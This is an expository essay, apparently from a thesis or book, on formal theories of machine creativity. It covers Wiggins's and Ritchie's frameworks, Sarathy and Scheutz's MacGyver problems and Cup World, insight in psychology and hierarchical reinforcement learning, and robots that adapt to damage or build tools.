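The measures of Mayer and colleagues assign an infinite cost to a task that a system cannot do, such as retrieving the box from the gap, but they do not describe how the system might become able to do it. Formal theories of creativity start with that question. Researchers using these theories treat everything a system could come up with as a space, state the rules that bound it, and ask what has to change for the system to come up with something outside it.

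### Wiggins's three sets of rules

*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) separates the rules that define a conceptual space from the rules that guide a search through it, a distinction Boden did not make. Later authors call Wiggins's formalism the Creative Systems Framework.

He starts from a universe *U* of all possible concepts (the letter no longer stands for Simon and Newell's set of states). A concept can be a melody, a theorem or a plan for fetching a box, and it may be incomplete. One member of *U* is the empty concept, from which a search can start. Three sets of rules then describe a creative system:

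- *R* determines which concepts are acceptable examples of the kind in question, such as chorales in Bach's style. The acceptable concepts form the conceptual space *C*, a part of *U*.
- *T* is the system's search technique. It takes a list of concepts the system has already considered and produces the next list.
- *E* evaluates concepts.

For the storeroom robot, the concepts are plans. Suppose *R* allows any plan built only from six particular actions, none of which uses a tray as a tool. *T* tries short plans before long ones and stops at eight steps. A plan passes *E* if the box ends up on the bench undamaged. The robot can consider 6 + 6² + … + 6⁸ plans, or about two million.

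In symbols, *C* = ⟦*R*⟧(*U*). The double brackets turn the written rules *R* into a function that gives every concept a score between 0 and 1, and *C* contains the concepts that score at least 0.5. The function ⟨⟨*R*, *T*, *E*⟩⟩ carries out one round of search. Applying it repeatedly, starting from the empty concept, yields everything the system can reach. The system is creative in the exploratory sense if this search finds new concepts in *C* that are valuable according to *E*.

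Suppose the robot finds no plan that frees the box. If the shelf is on castors, there may be a ten-step plan that rolls it aside. That plan lies in *C*, but *T* stops at eight steps, so the robot needs a different *T*. If only plans that use the tray as a tool would work, no search within *C* can succeed, and the robot needs a different *R*. Wiggins calls these changes T-transformation and R-transformation, and only R-transformation corresponds to what Boden calls transformational creativity. Kekulé changed an *R* that chemists shared. A music student who learns to harmonise chorales in Bach's style as well as an expert organist changes only her own *T*, because the rules of the style stay the same.

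Wiggins also names three ways a system can get stuck. In "generative uninspiration", the search reaches nothing of value, although *C* may contain something valuable. The usual remedy is to change *T*. In "conceptual uninspiration", *C* contains nothing of value, and the system has to change *R* or its standards. In "hopeless uninspiration", *U* contains nothing of value, and only the designer can help.

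A search can also produce results outside *C*, which Wiggins calls aberration. For example, a fault in the planner might produce a plan that puts the tray under the box. If the plan meets the criteria in *E*, the system can use it as an example to learn a wider *R*. If it doesn't, the system can adjust *T* to avoid producing such plans again.

### Searching through the rules

To change *R* or *T* deliberately, a system needs some way to generate new rules and compare them. Wiggins assumes that the system expresses its rules in a language *L*. A set of rules is then an expression in *L*, and the system can search through such expressions just as it searches through plans. He writes the two kinds of search in the same form:

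object level: ⟨*U*, *L*, ⟦.⟧, ⟨⟨.⟩⟩, *R*, *T*, *E*⟩

meta-level: ⟨*L*, *L*_L, ⟦.⟧, ⟨⟨.⟩⟩, *R*_L, *T*_L, *E*_L⟩

The system searches the universe of concepts at the object level and the language of rules at the meta-level, where it uses a further language *L*_L to describe how to build new rules from old ones. *R*_L selects the well-formed rule sets, *T*_L generates candidates and *E*_L evaluates them. Wiggins's minimum standard for *E*_L is that the new rules make available at least one new concept that is valuable under *E*. A new action that never helps the robot deliver anything would fail this standard.

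Transformational creativity is therefore exploratory creativity at the meta-level, a search through alternative sets of rules. Wiggins adds that a creator must be "in some sense aware" of its own rules to search this way. A robot whose rules changed by accident would show what he calls serendipitous creativity, even if the change helped.

*A closer look at creativity as search* (Ritchie, 2012) simplifies the framework to four parts and makes the language *L* optional. *P* is the set of possible concepts of one type, such as all finite sequences of words. *N* scores how acceptable each concept is, from 0 to 1, and *V* scores how valuable it is. *Q* is now the search method instead of a set of operators. In a poetry generator that Ritchie describes, *N* is the grammar that every text must satisfy, *V* scores rhythm and closeness to an intended meaning, and *Q* is a genetic algorithm.

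Ritchie also distinguishes what a system can reach with unlimited search from what it can reach in *m* steps:

reachable in *m* steps from *B* = all concepts that appear in *B*, *Q*(*B*), *Q*(*Q*(*B*)), … up to *m* applications of *Q*

Here *B* is the set of concepts the system starts with. Even if a plan is reachable in principle, the system may not be able to reach it in the time available.

At Ritchie's meta-level, the system searches through triples (*N*, *V*, *Q*), each describing a possible object-level system. Wiggins had not defined when one object-level system is a transformation of another, so Ritchie does. A new triple is a revision of the old one if it differs from the old one and the meta-level search can reach it from there. It is also a transformation if *N* has changed. Letting the robot search ten steps deep is only a revision, while letting it use trays as tools is a transformation.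 Wiggins's T-transformation is therefore not a transformation in Ritchie's sense. *N* does not measure value, and *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) adds that a transformation is creative only if it is valued.

### MacGyver problems

Wiggins and Ritchie do not specify what a robot's concepts and rules are. *MacGyver Problems* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2018) describes them in terms from automated planning. The name comes from a television hero who escapes danger with whatever objects are at hand.

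A planning domain (*S*, *A*, γ) consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function γ, which gives the state that results from an action. Each state is a collection of facts, such as "the box is on the bench". Let Γ(*D*, *s*) be the set of all states that an agent can reach from state *s* by any sequence of actions in domain *D*. The definitions then build on one another:

1. The **universe** contains every state, action and transition that any agent of any kind could perceive or bring about.
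2. A **world** *W* is the part of the universe open to one species of agent, given its sensors and actuators. Two robots of the same model share a world.
3. An **agent subdomain** Σᵢ is the part of that world the agent is aware of at time *i*. It lacks some of the world's states, actions or transitions.
4. A **MacGyver problem** consists of a world, a starting state *s*₀ and a goal *g* that the agent cannot reach within its subdomain but could reach in its world.
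5. A **domain modification** extends or contracts the subdomain. An extension adds something from the world that the agent was missing, which it may get by observing, by examining itself, or from someone's advice.
6. An **insightful strategy** is a plan together with a set of domain modifications that bring the goal within reach.

If *S*_g is the set of states in which the goal holds, the condition for a MacGyver problem is

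*S*_g ∩ Γ(*W*, *s*₀) ≠ ∅ and *S*_g ∩ Γ(Σᵢ, *s*₀) = ∅

This condition means that some sequence of actions in the agent's world leads to the goal, but no sequence of the actions the agent now knows does. It follows Sarathy and Scheutz's verbal definition rather than their printed formula, which requires the goal to hold in *every* state that is reachable in the world but not in the subdomain. Under that formula, the box would have to be on the bench even in the state where the robot has used its new skill to push the tray into the gap and left it there. The formula also allows goal states that the agent can already reach.

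An insightful strategy takes the agent from Σᵢ and *s*₀ to a new subdomain Σⱼ and a new state *s*ⱼ, from which it can reach the goal. The state matters as well as the subdomain because the agent's experiments can move objects. A robot that learns to scoop but jams the box deeper into the gap while practising may still be unable to get it out.

An agent may reach an insightful strategy through many small modifications rather than all at once. It still has to find the plan afterwards, which can be hard, and an extension can make that search harder. If the storeroom robot adds "scoop" to its six actions, the number of plans with up to eight steps rises from about 2.0 million to 6.7 million. Removing irrelevant actions would help, but Sarathy and Scheutz work out only the case of extensions.

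If we treat plans as concepts, a MacGyver problem is a case of what Wiggins calls conceptual uninspiration, because no plan made of known actions is valuable. A valuable plan does exist in the world, but it requires actions the agent doesn't yet know.

### Why the agent needs heuristics

If the number of states is finite, one can always decide whether a problem is a MacGyver problem by searching the agent's subdomain exhaustively for a plan and, if there is none, searching the world. But Sarathy and Scheutz state that this decision is EXPSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

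The memory requirement is large because compact descriptions stand for very many facts. With ten objects to fill each of its three places, the single relation "*a* lies between *b* and *c*" covers 10³ = 1,000 possible facts. Each fact can be true or false, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. A fourth place would raise the number of facts to 10,000.

Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, sketch the proof. The problem is in EXPSPACE because it reduces to two ordinary planning questions, one about the subdomain and one about the world, each of which is in EXPSPACE. To show that it is as hard as planning in general, they take any planning problem and construct a world by adding a goal state and an action that reaches it from every state. The agent knows only the original domain. The goal is now always reachable in the world, so this is a MacGyver problem exactly when the original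 problem has no solution. A fast way to recognise MacGyver problems would therefore be a fast way to settle any planning question. The sketch states this equivalence backwards, with "has a solution" in place of "has no solution", but the theorem still holds because deciding whether a plan exists takes the same memory as deciding that none does.

This is a worst-case result, and small problems may be easy to classify. Even then, the test needs a complete description of the world, and the agent is missing part of it by definition. The agent can observe only that its search has failed so far. It cannot tell from this alone whether it needs to search longer, change its subdomain or give up.

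Sarathy and Scheutz conclude that the agent must rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work. No single heuristic can guide an agent through all MacGyver problems, and even one problem will probably need several. These heuristics suggest how the agent might change its representation of the problem, whereas planning researchers often regard heuristics as a substitute for exact search that takes less computation.

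### Cup World

Sarathy and Scheutz illustrate this with a small domain called Cup World. A robot with a gripper stands at a table with three locations, L1, L2 and L3, a block and a cup. Its planner has one action, pick-and-place, which bundles six movements: reach for, grasp, lift, move over, set down and release. Moving the block from L1 to L3 takes a single pick-and-place. The task becomes a MacGyver problem if the gripper must not touch the block. One possible route to a solution goes as follows:

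1. The robot unpacks pick-and-place and plans with the six movements separately. This fails, because grasping the block means touching it.
2. It sets itself an easier goal, to move the block without picking it up. Touching is allowed for now, but lifting is not.
3. Moving an object over normally requires the robot to hold it in the air. The robot drops this requirement and so obtains a new action, *nudge*.
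4. It tries the action on the cup and notices that the cup changes location without being picked up. It can now reach the easier goal. It nudges the cup away from L2, nudges the block from L1 to L2, carries the cup back to L1, and nudges the block on to L3.
5. It relaxes other requirements. Setting something down normally requires a free location. Without that rule, the robot can turn the cup over and put it down on top of the block, and when it does so, the block disappears from view.
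6. To account for this, the robot assumes a new relation between the block, the cup and the location, and it defines the action *cover*, which brings the relation about. A person may later tell it that the word for the relation is "enclosed".
7. Through more experiments, it learns that a block under a cup moves along with the cup. This gives it the action *scoot*. It can now cover the block at L1 and scoot it to L3 without touching it.

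Two extensions of the subdomain made this possible. One added nudging, and the other added covering, scooting and the relation "enclosed". The easier goal in step 2 was itself a MacGyver problem until the robot could nudge, so the robot solved a hard MacGyver problem by first solving an easier one.

Sarathy and Scheutz present this as a blueprint and do not report a robot that did it. They wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet achieved a general solution to MacGyver problems. They also knew the answer when they chose the heuristics, whereas a robot would have to find the useful changes among many useless ones. If its six movements had ten requirements in total, there would be 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to drop one or more. Sarathy and Scheutz do not explain why the robot would turn the cup over above the block before trying hundreds of other things.

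The example also assumes that the robot can recognise cups and blocks and tell whether a cup is upright. In the real world, it might have to form such categories itself from camera images and continuous movements. Sarathy and Scheutz call such tasks "infinite" MacGyver problems but only outline them.

### How this separates the three abilities

The reachability condition can be used to contrast creativity with robustness and flexibility. This contrast follows from Sarathy and Scheutz's definitions. They do not draw it themselves, since they offer their problems as a challenge for both flexibility and creativity.

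| Ability | What the agent faces | Where the solution lies |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The same goal from a disturbed state *s*₀′ | Inside Γ(Σ, *s*₀′), by the usual plan or a corrected one |
| Flexibility | A different goal | Inside Γ(Σ, *s*₀), by a different plan |
| Creativity | A goal that no sequence of known actions reaches | Outside Γ(Σ, *s*₀) but inside Γ(*W*, *s*₀) |

A damaged robot does not always have to go beyond its subdomain to complete its task. The robot with the broken finger finds the solution inside its subdomain if it already has a pushing action, but faces a MacGyver problem if it has to invent pushing. An observer who only counts deliveries will record it as robust in both cases.

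The contrast covers transformational creativity but not exploratory creativity. A mathematician who finds a surprising proof from familiar axioms stays within the space those axioms define, so according to the table her achievement would count as flexibility.

Leaving the old space does not make an agent creative either. Sarathy and Scheutz count advice and instruction among the ways to extend a subdomain. If a storeroom worker tells the robot to use the tray as a scoop, the robot solves a MacGyver problem, but the idea was the worker's. A robot that turns a corner and sees a corridor missing from its map also extends its subdomain, but few people would call this creative. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022), a survey, has the same difficulty. It includes methods in which an agent searches a larger space for concepts outside its initial one, then raises the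 question of whether all search and all reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) would count as creative problem solving. To exclude such cases, a definition must also consider how the agent arrived at the extension.

### The objection from levels of description

Wiggins's result that transformation is exploration at the meta-level can be used to argue against distinguishing the two at all. In Sarathy and Scheutz's definitions, anything an agent adds to its subdomain must already belong to its world, and the world is fixed. Suppose the world contains 20 actions and the robot knows 6 of them. It can add any selection of the other 14, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible lists of actions, and a program could try them one by one. The program's designer would see this as an ordinary search through a fixed set, even though each new list would look like a transformation to someone observing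 the robot's planner.

Johnson makes a broader version of this objection in *Search and notions of creativity*, arguing that everything people create lies within the space of physically possible actions, so one can describe any creative act as exploration of that space.

As with the tray, describing the same example differently can remove the boundary between searching a problem space and changing it. In Cup World, the lift action has a parameter for how far the object goes up. If the planner could set this to zero, "lift by zero centimetres, then move over" would be a nudge, and the robot would have had it from the start. *The MacGyver Test* describes a similar case, in which a robot has to tighten a screw without a screwdriver. The robot's actions apply only to tools designed for screws, so using a coin requires a change to the domain. If the programmer had written the same actions for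 any object that fits the slot, the coin would already have been an option. Wiggins concedes that changes to *R*, changes to *T* and lucky finds within *C* are probably often indistinguishable from outside.

The best reply is that the boundary is relative to a particular agent at a particular time. Once we fix Σᵢ, no sequence of the agent's actions reaches the goal, even though a larger space contains a solution. Similarly, the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) describes the deepest creativity as thinking something one could not have thought before, given the conceptual spaces in one's mind.

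Velardo and Vallati (2016), in *A General Framework for Describing Creative Agents*, likewise describe limits that can change within limits that are fixed. They treat internal constraints as so basic to a system that a system with different ones is a new system. For example, no human painter can make a painting a micron wide. External constraints, such as a musical culture, can change through learning. A musician who has heard only African music cannot write in a Western classical style, but she can learn to. By the same reasoning, a longer arm would make the storeroom robot a different robot, while learning to use the tray changes what the same robot can do.

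The two levels of search also differ in how much work each test can take, even though they have the same form. The robot tests a plan by checking whether it delivers the box, but to test a list of actions, it may have to search through all the plans those actions allow. With 16,384 lists and at least two million plans for each, that is more than 30 billion plans.

The natural level of description is the one at which the agent searches. If its planner chooses among named actions, those actions make up the subdomain, regardless of what else its motors could do. On this view, nudging was new only to a planner that could not set the lifting distance to zero.

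### What the reply costs

Whether a robot has transformed its problem space depends on when we start measuring. Suppose the robot spends a night playing with trays, discovers scooping, and uses it the next morning to free a box. If we measure from the evening, it has transformed its space, but if we measure from the morning, it has only used an action already in its repertoire. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) likewise concludes that, in real cases, one cannot tell transformational creativity from well-prepared exploratory creativity without a fixed starting point for the exploration.

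Whether a problem calls for creativity depends on what the agent already knows, so removing knowledge from an agent can create opportunities for it to be creative. Suppose an engineer deletes the "nudge" action from one of two identical robots. If that robot works out how to nudge again, it has solved a MacGyver problem, while the other robot does the same task as a routine. The number of MacGyver problems a robot has solved is therefore a guide to its ability only if we also know what it could do at the start. Colin and colleagues propose dividing the credit between developer and program by asking who supplied the search space, whether the program could modify it, and in what ways.

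The same objection applies one level up. If a designer gives the Cup World robot six heuristics for changing its subdomain, the subdomains it can produce with them also form a fixed set. The robot can go beyond its original list of actions, but not beyond this set unless it can also change the heuristics. Wiggins notes that one could add further levels in the same way but does not pursue the idea. Anyone who claims that a system transforms its problem space should therefore state which level they mean and which rules stay fixed.

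The boundary also does not measure how important a change is. Under Ritchie's definition, a transformation may alter the acceptability of only one concept. Ritchie suggests that people who reserve the word for radical changes may want a stricter definition. Wiggins compares such a case with discovering something that was in *C* all along but extremely hard to find, and judges that the discovery may well be more significant. This is a problem for Boden's view that the highest creativity comes from transforming a space. *The transformational creativity hypothesis* considers how a more precise account of conceptual spaces would allow experiments to refute this view.

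Some systems may also have no sharp boundary between exploration and transformation. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) argues that the two differ in degree, because some limits on a search are strict rules and others are only biases. Suppose a robot explores at random, makes one attempt per second, and has a one in a billion chance of trying the tray each time. It can reach scooping in principle, but will take about 32 years on average to try it. Under Ritchie's limit of *m* steps, scooping could count as out of reach for any realistic *m*. Changing the bias would then have the same practical effect as adding a new action, so whether a change counts as transformation depends on a time limit as well as on an agent and a starting point.

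All of this assumes that someone can list the agent's states and actions. For a symbolic planner, an engineer can read them from the program. A neural network that turns camera images directly into arm movements has no such list, and its possible outputs include nearly every movement the arm can make. A tester can observe the network in many situations, but cannot conclude from a thousand trials without scooping that it was unable to scoop.

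## How an agent can restructure a problem

The storeroom robot may know that it needs a new action to free the box but not how to find one. Psychologists have studied how people find a new approach when they are stuck, mostly with small puzzles that look easier than they are. In the nine-dot problem, a person has to connect nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pen. The solution needs lines that extend beyond the square and turn where there is no dot. In one experiment that Colin and colleagues cite, fewer than 5% of people solved it, even when the experimenters tried to keep them from fixating on the square.

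### Search, impasse, restructuring, test

Colin and colleagues describe four steps in solving such a puzzle. A person first searches the problem space that the puzzle suggests, then reaches an impasse when every approach in it has failed. Next, the person restructures the problem by changing how they represent it, which brings the solution or at least a feeling of great progress. That feeling is sometimes mistaken, so the last step is to test the idea. Psychologists call restructuring "insight" when it follows an impasse and brings sudden progress, though they disagree about how sudden it is.

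Restructuring can change which actions the person allows, as when someone stops assuming that the lines must stay inside the square. It can also change how the person divides the problem into parts. In another puzzle, matches form a false equation in Roman numerals, and people must correct it by moving one match. They find it easier to turn IV into VI than to turn XI into VI. According to the experimenters, this is because people see IV as two symbols, which they can rearrange, but see X as one and don't think of taking it apart. A change of heuristic also counts as restructuring.

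An agent may also restructure a problem because it learns something new. If the storeroom robot pushes against the shelf and feels it roll, it may add "move the shelf" to its list of actions while it still has other ideas to try. Colin and colleagues regard this as analytic problem-solving and reserve "insight" for restructuring that failure triggers.

### Ohlsson's layers

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century believed that people restructure a problem by setting aside their experience and looking at the problem afresh. Colin and colleagues reject this, partly because people do better on the nine-dot problem after relevant practice. Experience seems to help people get past an impasse as well as causing it.

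A theory in Stellan Ohlsson's 2011 book accounts for both effects. In Colin and colleagues' summary, the mind passes what it perceives through layers of processing units. Early layers hold broad interpretations of the situation, and later ones hold more specific choices. Each unit sends activation forward through connections whose strength reflects past success, and the most active unit in a layer suppresses the others. When a choice fails, negative feedback lowers the activation of the unit responsible for it, and part of the feedback travels back to earlier layers.

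Suppose an early layer contains two readings of the tray, "cargo" with an activation of 0.9 and "tool" with 0.45. While "cargo" has the higher activation, the later layers activate only ways of getting the box out with the gripper. Each of them fails, and each failure lowers the activation of "cargo" by 0.1. After five failures "cargo" is at 0.4, below "tool", and activation in the later layers spreads to a different set of choices, such as pushing, scooping and levering. An onlooker would see the approach change completely after the fifth failure, but not before. The same mechanism can also produce small changes, since a switch in the last layer would only have moved the robot from one grasp to another.

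Colin and colleagues point out that no neuroscientific evidence supports the theory. Such evidence is hard to get, because each person can have a given insight only once. The theory is also too sketchy to program directly, since a programmer would still have to decide details such as how much activation each failure removes and how far back the feedback travels. And the system can switch to the "tool" reading only if it already has that reading, with some connection to useful actions.

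### Options in reinforcement learning

Colin and colleagues find a more precise counterpart to insight in hierarchical reinforcement learning, which machine-learning researchers developed for other purposes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state *s* chooses an action *a* and lands in a new state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). It also receives a reward, a number that might be 1 when the box reaches the bench and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards:

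*G* = *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a box that arrives on the fifth action is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and one that arrives on the tenth is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Many agents improve their policy by estimating *V*(*s*), the return they can expect from state *s*, and comparing the estimate with what happens next:

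error = *R* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

If the robot expected 0.66, received no reward and landed in a state it values at 0.3, the error is 0 + 0.27 − 0.66 = −0.39. A run of negative errors means outcomes are repeatedly worse than the agent expected.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds options. An option packages a whole course of action so that the agent can choose it in one go. It has three parts:

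- a starting set *I*, the states in which the agent may begin the option
- a policy π, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a stopping rule β(*s*), the probability that the option ends in state *s*

The storeroom robot might have learned an option "pull with a stick" while fetching parcels from under a bench. The robot can start this option whenever it holds something long and stiff. The policy puts the far end behind the object and draws it in. The stopping probability is 1 once the object is within reach and 0.05 everywhere else, so an attempt that never brings the object within reach ends after 20 steps on average.

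Options help an agent explore farther. A robot that picks at random among four directions will push ten times in a row in a given direction about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ ≈ 1.05 million). If an option to push ten times in that direction is added as a fifth choice, the robot will pick it one time in five.

Each option can also have its own description of the state, which leaves out whatever its policy does not need. Colin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must reach a point on the other side of a wall. One option steers by the agent's coordinates. Its description does not include walls, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall while it slowly adjusts its policy, and it runs out of time. Another option follows walls, and it succeeds at once.

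Colin and colleagues compare this process to insight. Running an option and adjusting it corresponds to search, and repeated negative errors correspond to the impasse. Switching to another option corresponds to restructuring, because the new option can bring a different description of the state, different available actions and different expectations about what will work. These match the three kinds of change that psychologists have found in people. The agent then tries the new option and adapts it where it fits badly. It sometimes fails, as people do when they try a promising idea.

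In 2016, Colin and colleagues knew of no agent, simulated or physical, that had shown insight of the kind seen in primates and crows. One open problem was how long an agent should persist with an option. An agent that switches whenever another option looks slightly better may go back and forth without getting far with either, and one that is too patient keeps repeating an approach that fails. Another problem was how an agent can discover useful options. It is also uncertain whether insight requires a hierarchy. The survey *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes a 2019 model of an experiment on insight in pigeons that used only basic reinforcement learning.

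### Is choosing among stored options creative?

Colin and colleagues discuss an objection to their parallel. If restructuring means fetching another problem space from memory, the agent only reads the same problem in several familiar ways and produces nothing new, so it would be flexible but not creative. Experience with case-based reasoning, a related technique, gives the objection some support. Case-based reasoning systems store solved problems, retrieve the most similar one and adjust its solution. According to Gubenko, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Educational Robotics and Robot Creativity*, these systems work well on problems that resemble earlier ones but have limited success with novel ones.

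An agent needs insight precisely when a problem does not fit the problem space that first comes to mind, so the new element is the link between this problem and a policy that seemed unlikely to suit it. The retrieved policy often does not solve the problem without changes, so the agent has to adapt it, which leads to behaviour that was not in memory.

Suppose the storeroom robot, after everything else has failed, tries "pull with a stick" on the box in the gap. It has no stick, but the tray is stiff and long enough. The tray's edge slides under the box instead of hooking behind it, so the robot changes the angle until the box tips and comes out. Both the link and the final movement are new to the robot, and they work. Relative to the robot's own past, this meets the standard definition of creativity, so the reply succeeds to that extent.

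It is less successful at showing that the robot has gone beyond flexibility. Whether a policy is "unlikely" depends only on where the agent ranks it. A factory machine that tried its fifty programmed set-ups in order would also link a new problem to an unlikely policy if the right set-up came fortieth. Adaptation is better evidence, because it can produce a policy that nobody stored. But ordinary reinforcement learning does this too, and Colin and colleagues themselves class adjusting a policy within an option as exploration.

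The two parts of the reply are more convincing together. Suppose the agent at the wall has time for 100 adjustments, enough to reach a working policy from the wall-following option but not from the coordinate option. Switching to wall-following brings a solution within reach, much as a transformation does under Ritchie's limit of *m* steps. However, the solution was out of reach only from the option that was running. The whole agent, including its stored options and its rule for switching between them, could reach it from the beginning. Switching options is therefore a change of problem space for one part of the agent and flexibility for the whole. The whole agent has a better claim to creativity if it discovered wall-following itself than if a programmer supplied that option.

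### A six-legged robot that loses a leg

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) damaged a real six-legged robot in several ways and let it find a new gait without telling it what was wrong. The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers specify a gait.

Most of the work took place in simulation, before any damage. Cully and colleagues classified gaits by the share of time that each leg touches the ground, in steps of 25 percentage points from 0 to 100%. With five values for each of six legs, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 types. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, starts with random gaits and stores the fastest of each type in a map. It then repeatedly copies a stored gait, changes the copy at random and simulates it. If the copy is the first or the fastest of its type, it goes into the map. A changed copy often belongs to a different type from the original, so progress with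 one type helps with others. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks on one multi-core computer, the map held roughly 13,000 gaits with their simulated speeds.

The damaged robot uses this map to decide what to try. When it notices a drop in its performance, it tests a promising gait on the floor, measures the speed and corrects its predictions:

predicted speed of gait *x* = *P*(*x*) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(measured speeds − simulated speeds)

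*P*(*x*) is the simulated speed of *x*. The vector **k** contains the similarity of *x* to each gait tested so far, and the matrix **K** contains the similarities among the tested gaits. After a single trial, ignoring measurement noise, the correction is the shortfall in that trial multiplied by the similarity of *x* to the tested gait, which is between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the map predicts 0.40 m/s for gait A, 0.38 for gait B and 0.30 for gait C. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.10, which is 0.30 less than predicted. If B has a similarity of 0.8 to A, its prediction falls by 0.24, to 0.14. If C has a similarity of only 0.1 to A, its prediction falls by 0.03, to 0.27, so the robot tries C next. One bad trial can thus rule out many similar gaits. The robot also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The robot stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90%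 of the highest speed predicted for any gait.

Cully and colleagues ran the procedure 40 times for each condition and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The speeds for the adapted gaits are medians. The last two columns give the robustness ratio for each gait.

| Condition | Adapted gait (m/s) | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Ratio, adapted | Ratio, hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
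| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 | – | – |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds, and nine runs in ten took between 24 and 134 seconds. When Cully and colleagues ran a standard version of the same search method directly on the 36 numbers, without the map, it found no working gait. The map-based approach also worked on an eight-jointed arm with 14 combinations of stuck or misaligned joints, usually within 30 seconds.

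### Three labels for one recovery

The recovery is robustness at the level of the robot's job, which is to walk fast. With a leg missing, the robot keeps 66% of its speed, compared with 17% using the hand-designed gait.

At the level of gaits, the robot's recovery from damage is flexibility, because the robot switches from one stored gait to another. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the 66 seconds are mostly search cost. Their measure of adaptability excludes the two weeks of computing because they are part of the system's history. If robots of this design recovered from damage 1,000 times, the two weeks would average about 20 minutes of computing per recovery, far more than the trials take.

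Whether the recovery is also creative depends on when we start measuring, as with the robot that discovered scooping overnight. Before the simulation began, the system had no gait for five legs, and afterwards it had gaits that no engineer had written. These gaits were new to the system and useful, but the algorithm found them by exploration. It varied 36 parameters that the designers had chosen and never changed what those parameters represented.

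If we start measuring after the simulation, the new gait was already in the repertoire. The first part of Colin and colleagues' reply still applies, because the robot has to link an injury to a gait that did not look best at the start. The way it finds this link resembles Ohlsson's theory, since failures lower its expectations for whole groups of related choices. After it lost its middle left leg, large areas of high predicted speed disappeared from the map, and it settled on a gait that made little use of that leg. The second part of the reply does not apply, because the robot uses the stored gait unchanged.

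Cully and colleagues compare the period in which the robot stands still and builds its map with findings that sleep improves people's creativity. LORIA, one of the French laboratories involved, calls the research "creative adaptation" on its project page, *Machine learning for resilient & creative robots*. Calling the adaptation creative is defensible under the standard definition, but the robot never has to extend its problem space. It depends on some stored gait still working, and if none does, more trials will not help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) identifies the same assumption in a successor to the method, which relies on some policies that work well on an intact robot also working on a damaged one.

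### New actions and new tools

*Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes two phases by which an agent can go beyond a fixed repertoire. In the expansion phase, the agent generates new concepts (states or actions), and in the contraction phase that follows, it uses them to make a plan. In the paper's example, a robot has to get out of a room and leave the lights off. The lights stay off only while something presses a switch, and the robot only knows how to push a box onto empty floor. To succeed, it has to discover a new action, pushing the box onto the switch.

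The agent could push the box around at random until it landed there, but this takes too long in a larger room. The survey covers several methods that are more directed. Some robots split a known action into parts and recombine them, as in Cup World. Others "babble", trying out movements to see what effects they have. Levihn and Christensen's planner uses the failure itself to restructure the problem. It starts from the action that failed and works out which properties an object would need to make that action possible. A robot that cannot cross a hole would look for something it could use as a bridge. At the gap behind the shelf, it would look for something thin, stiff and longer than the gap is deep, which would lead it to the tray.

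If no suitable object is available, the robot may be able to build one. Lakshmi Nair, Sonia Chernova and others developed Robogyver, an architecture that combines a planner with supervised learning (training on labelled examples) so that a robot can construct tools from the objects around it. The number of possible constructions grows quickly with the number of parts. With ten objects, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to choose a handle and a head, and 720 ways to choose three parts in order. A learned model can rank the combinations so that the robot doesn't have to assemble most of them.

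Tool construction changes more of the problem space than the switch example does. The robot in that example gained one new action with a familiar box, whereas a robot that ties a hook to a stick also gains a new object and everything the object allows it to do. The robot still needs some ability to join things. Wicaksono and Sammut's system makes its tools on a 3D printer instead, so it needs the printer but doesn't have to find suitable parts or join them.

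Results in this field can be misleading because much of the research on substitute tools never has a robot use the tool. A program may pick a rock as the best replacement for a hammer and get full marks because the answer matches a list, without anyone checking whether the robot can lift the rock and hit a nail with it.

### Improvising with vision-language models

Recent systems get their ideas for tools from vision-language models. Gao and colleagues' system, which develops a tool and its movement together, gives the model the simulator's code, a picture of the scene and a description of the task. The model builds each tool out of simple shapes fixed to the end of the robot's arm and writes each movement as a list of positions for the arm. After every round of simulation, the system returns the best designs to the model and instructs it to change one aspect of a design or combine two. In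 a ball-gathering task, the balls bounced out over the top of the first scoop, and later versions had guard rails.

Across 12 simulated tasks, the scores were on average 64.7% better than with tools that the same kind of model built from people's descriptions. On the four tasks with existing tools, they were 24.3% better than with those tools. But the comparison with people was uneven. Only three people took part, they had five minutes per task, and their designs went through no rounds of improvement. The result shows that the whole procedure works better than a single human suggestion, but not that the model has better ideas than people. Gao and colleagues also tested everything in simulation, where attaching a new tool takes no time or effort.

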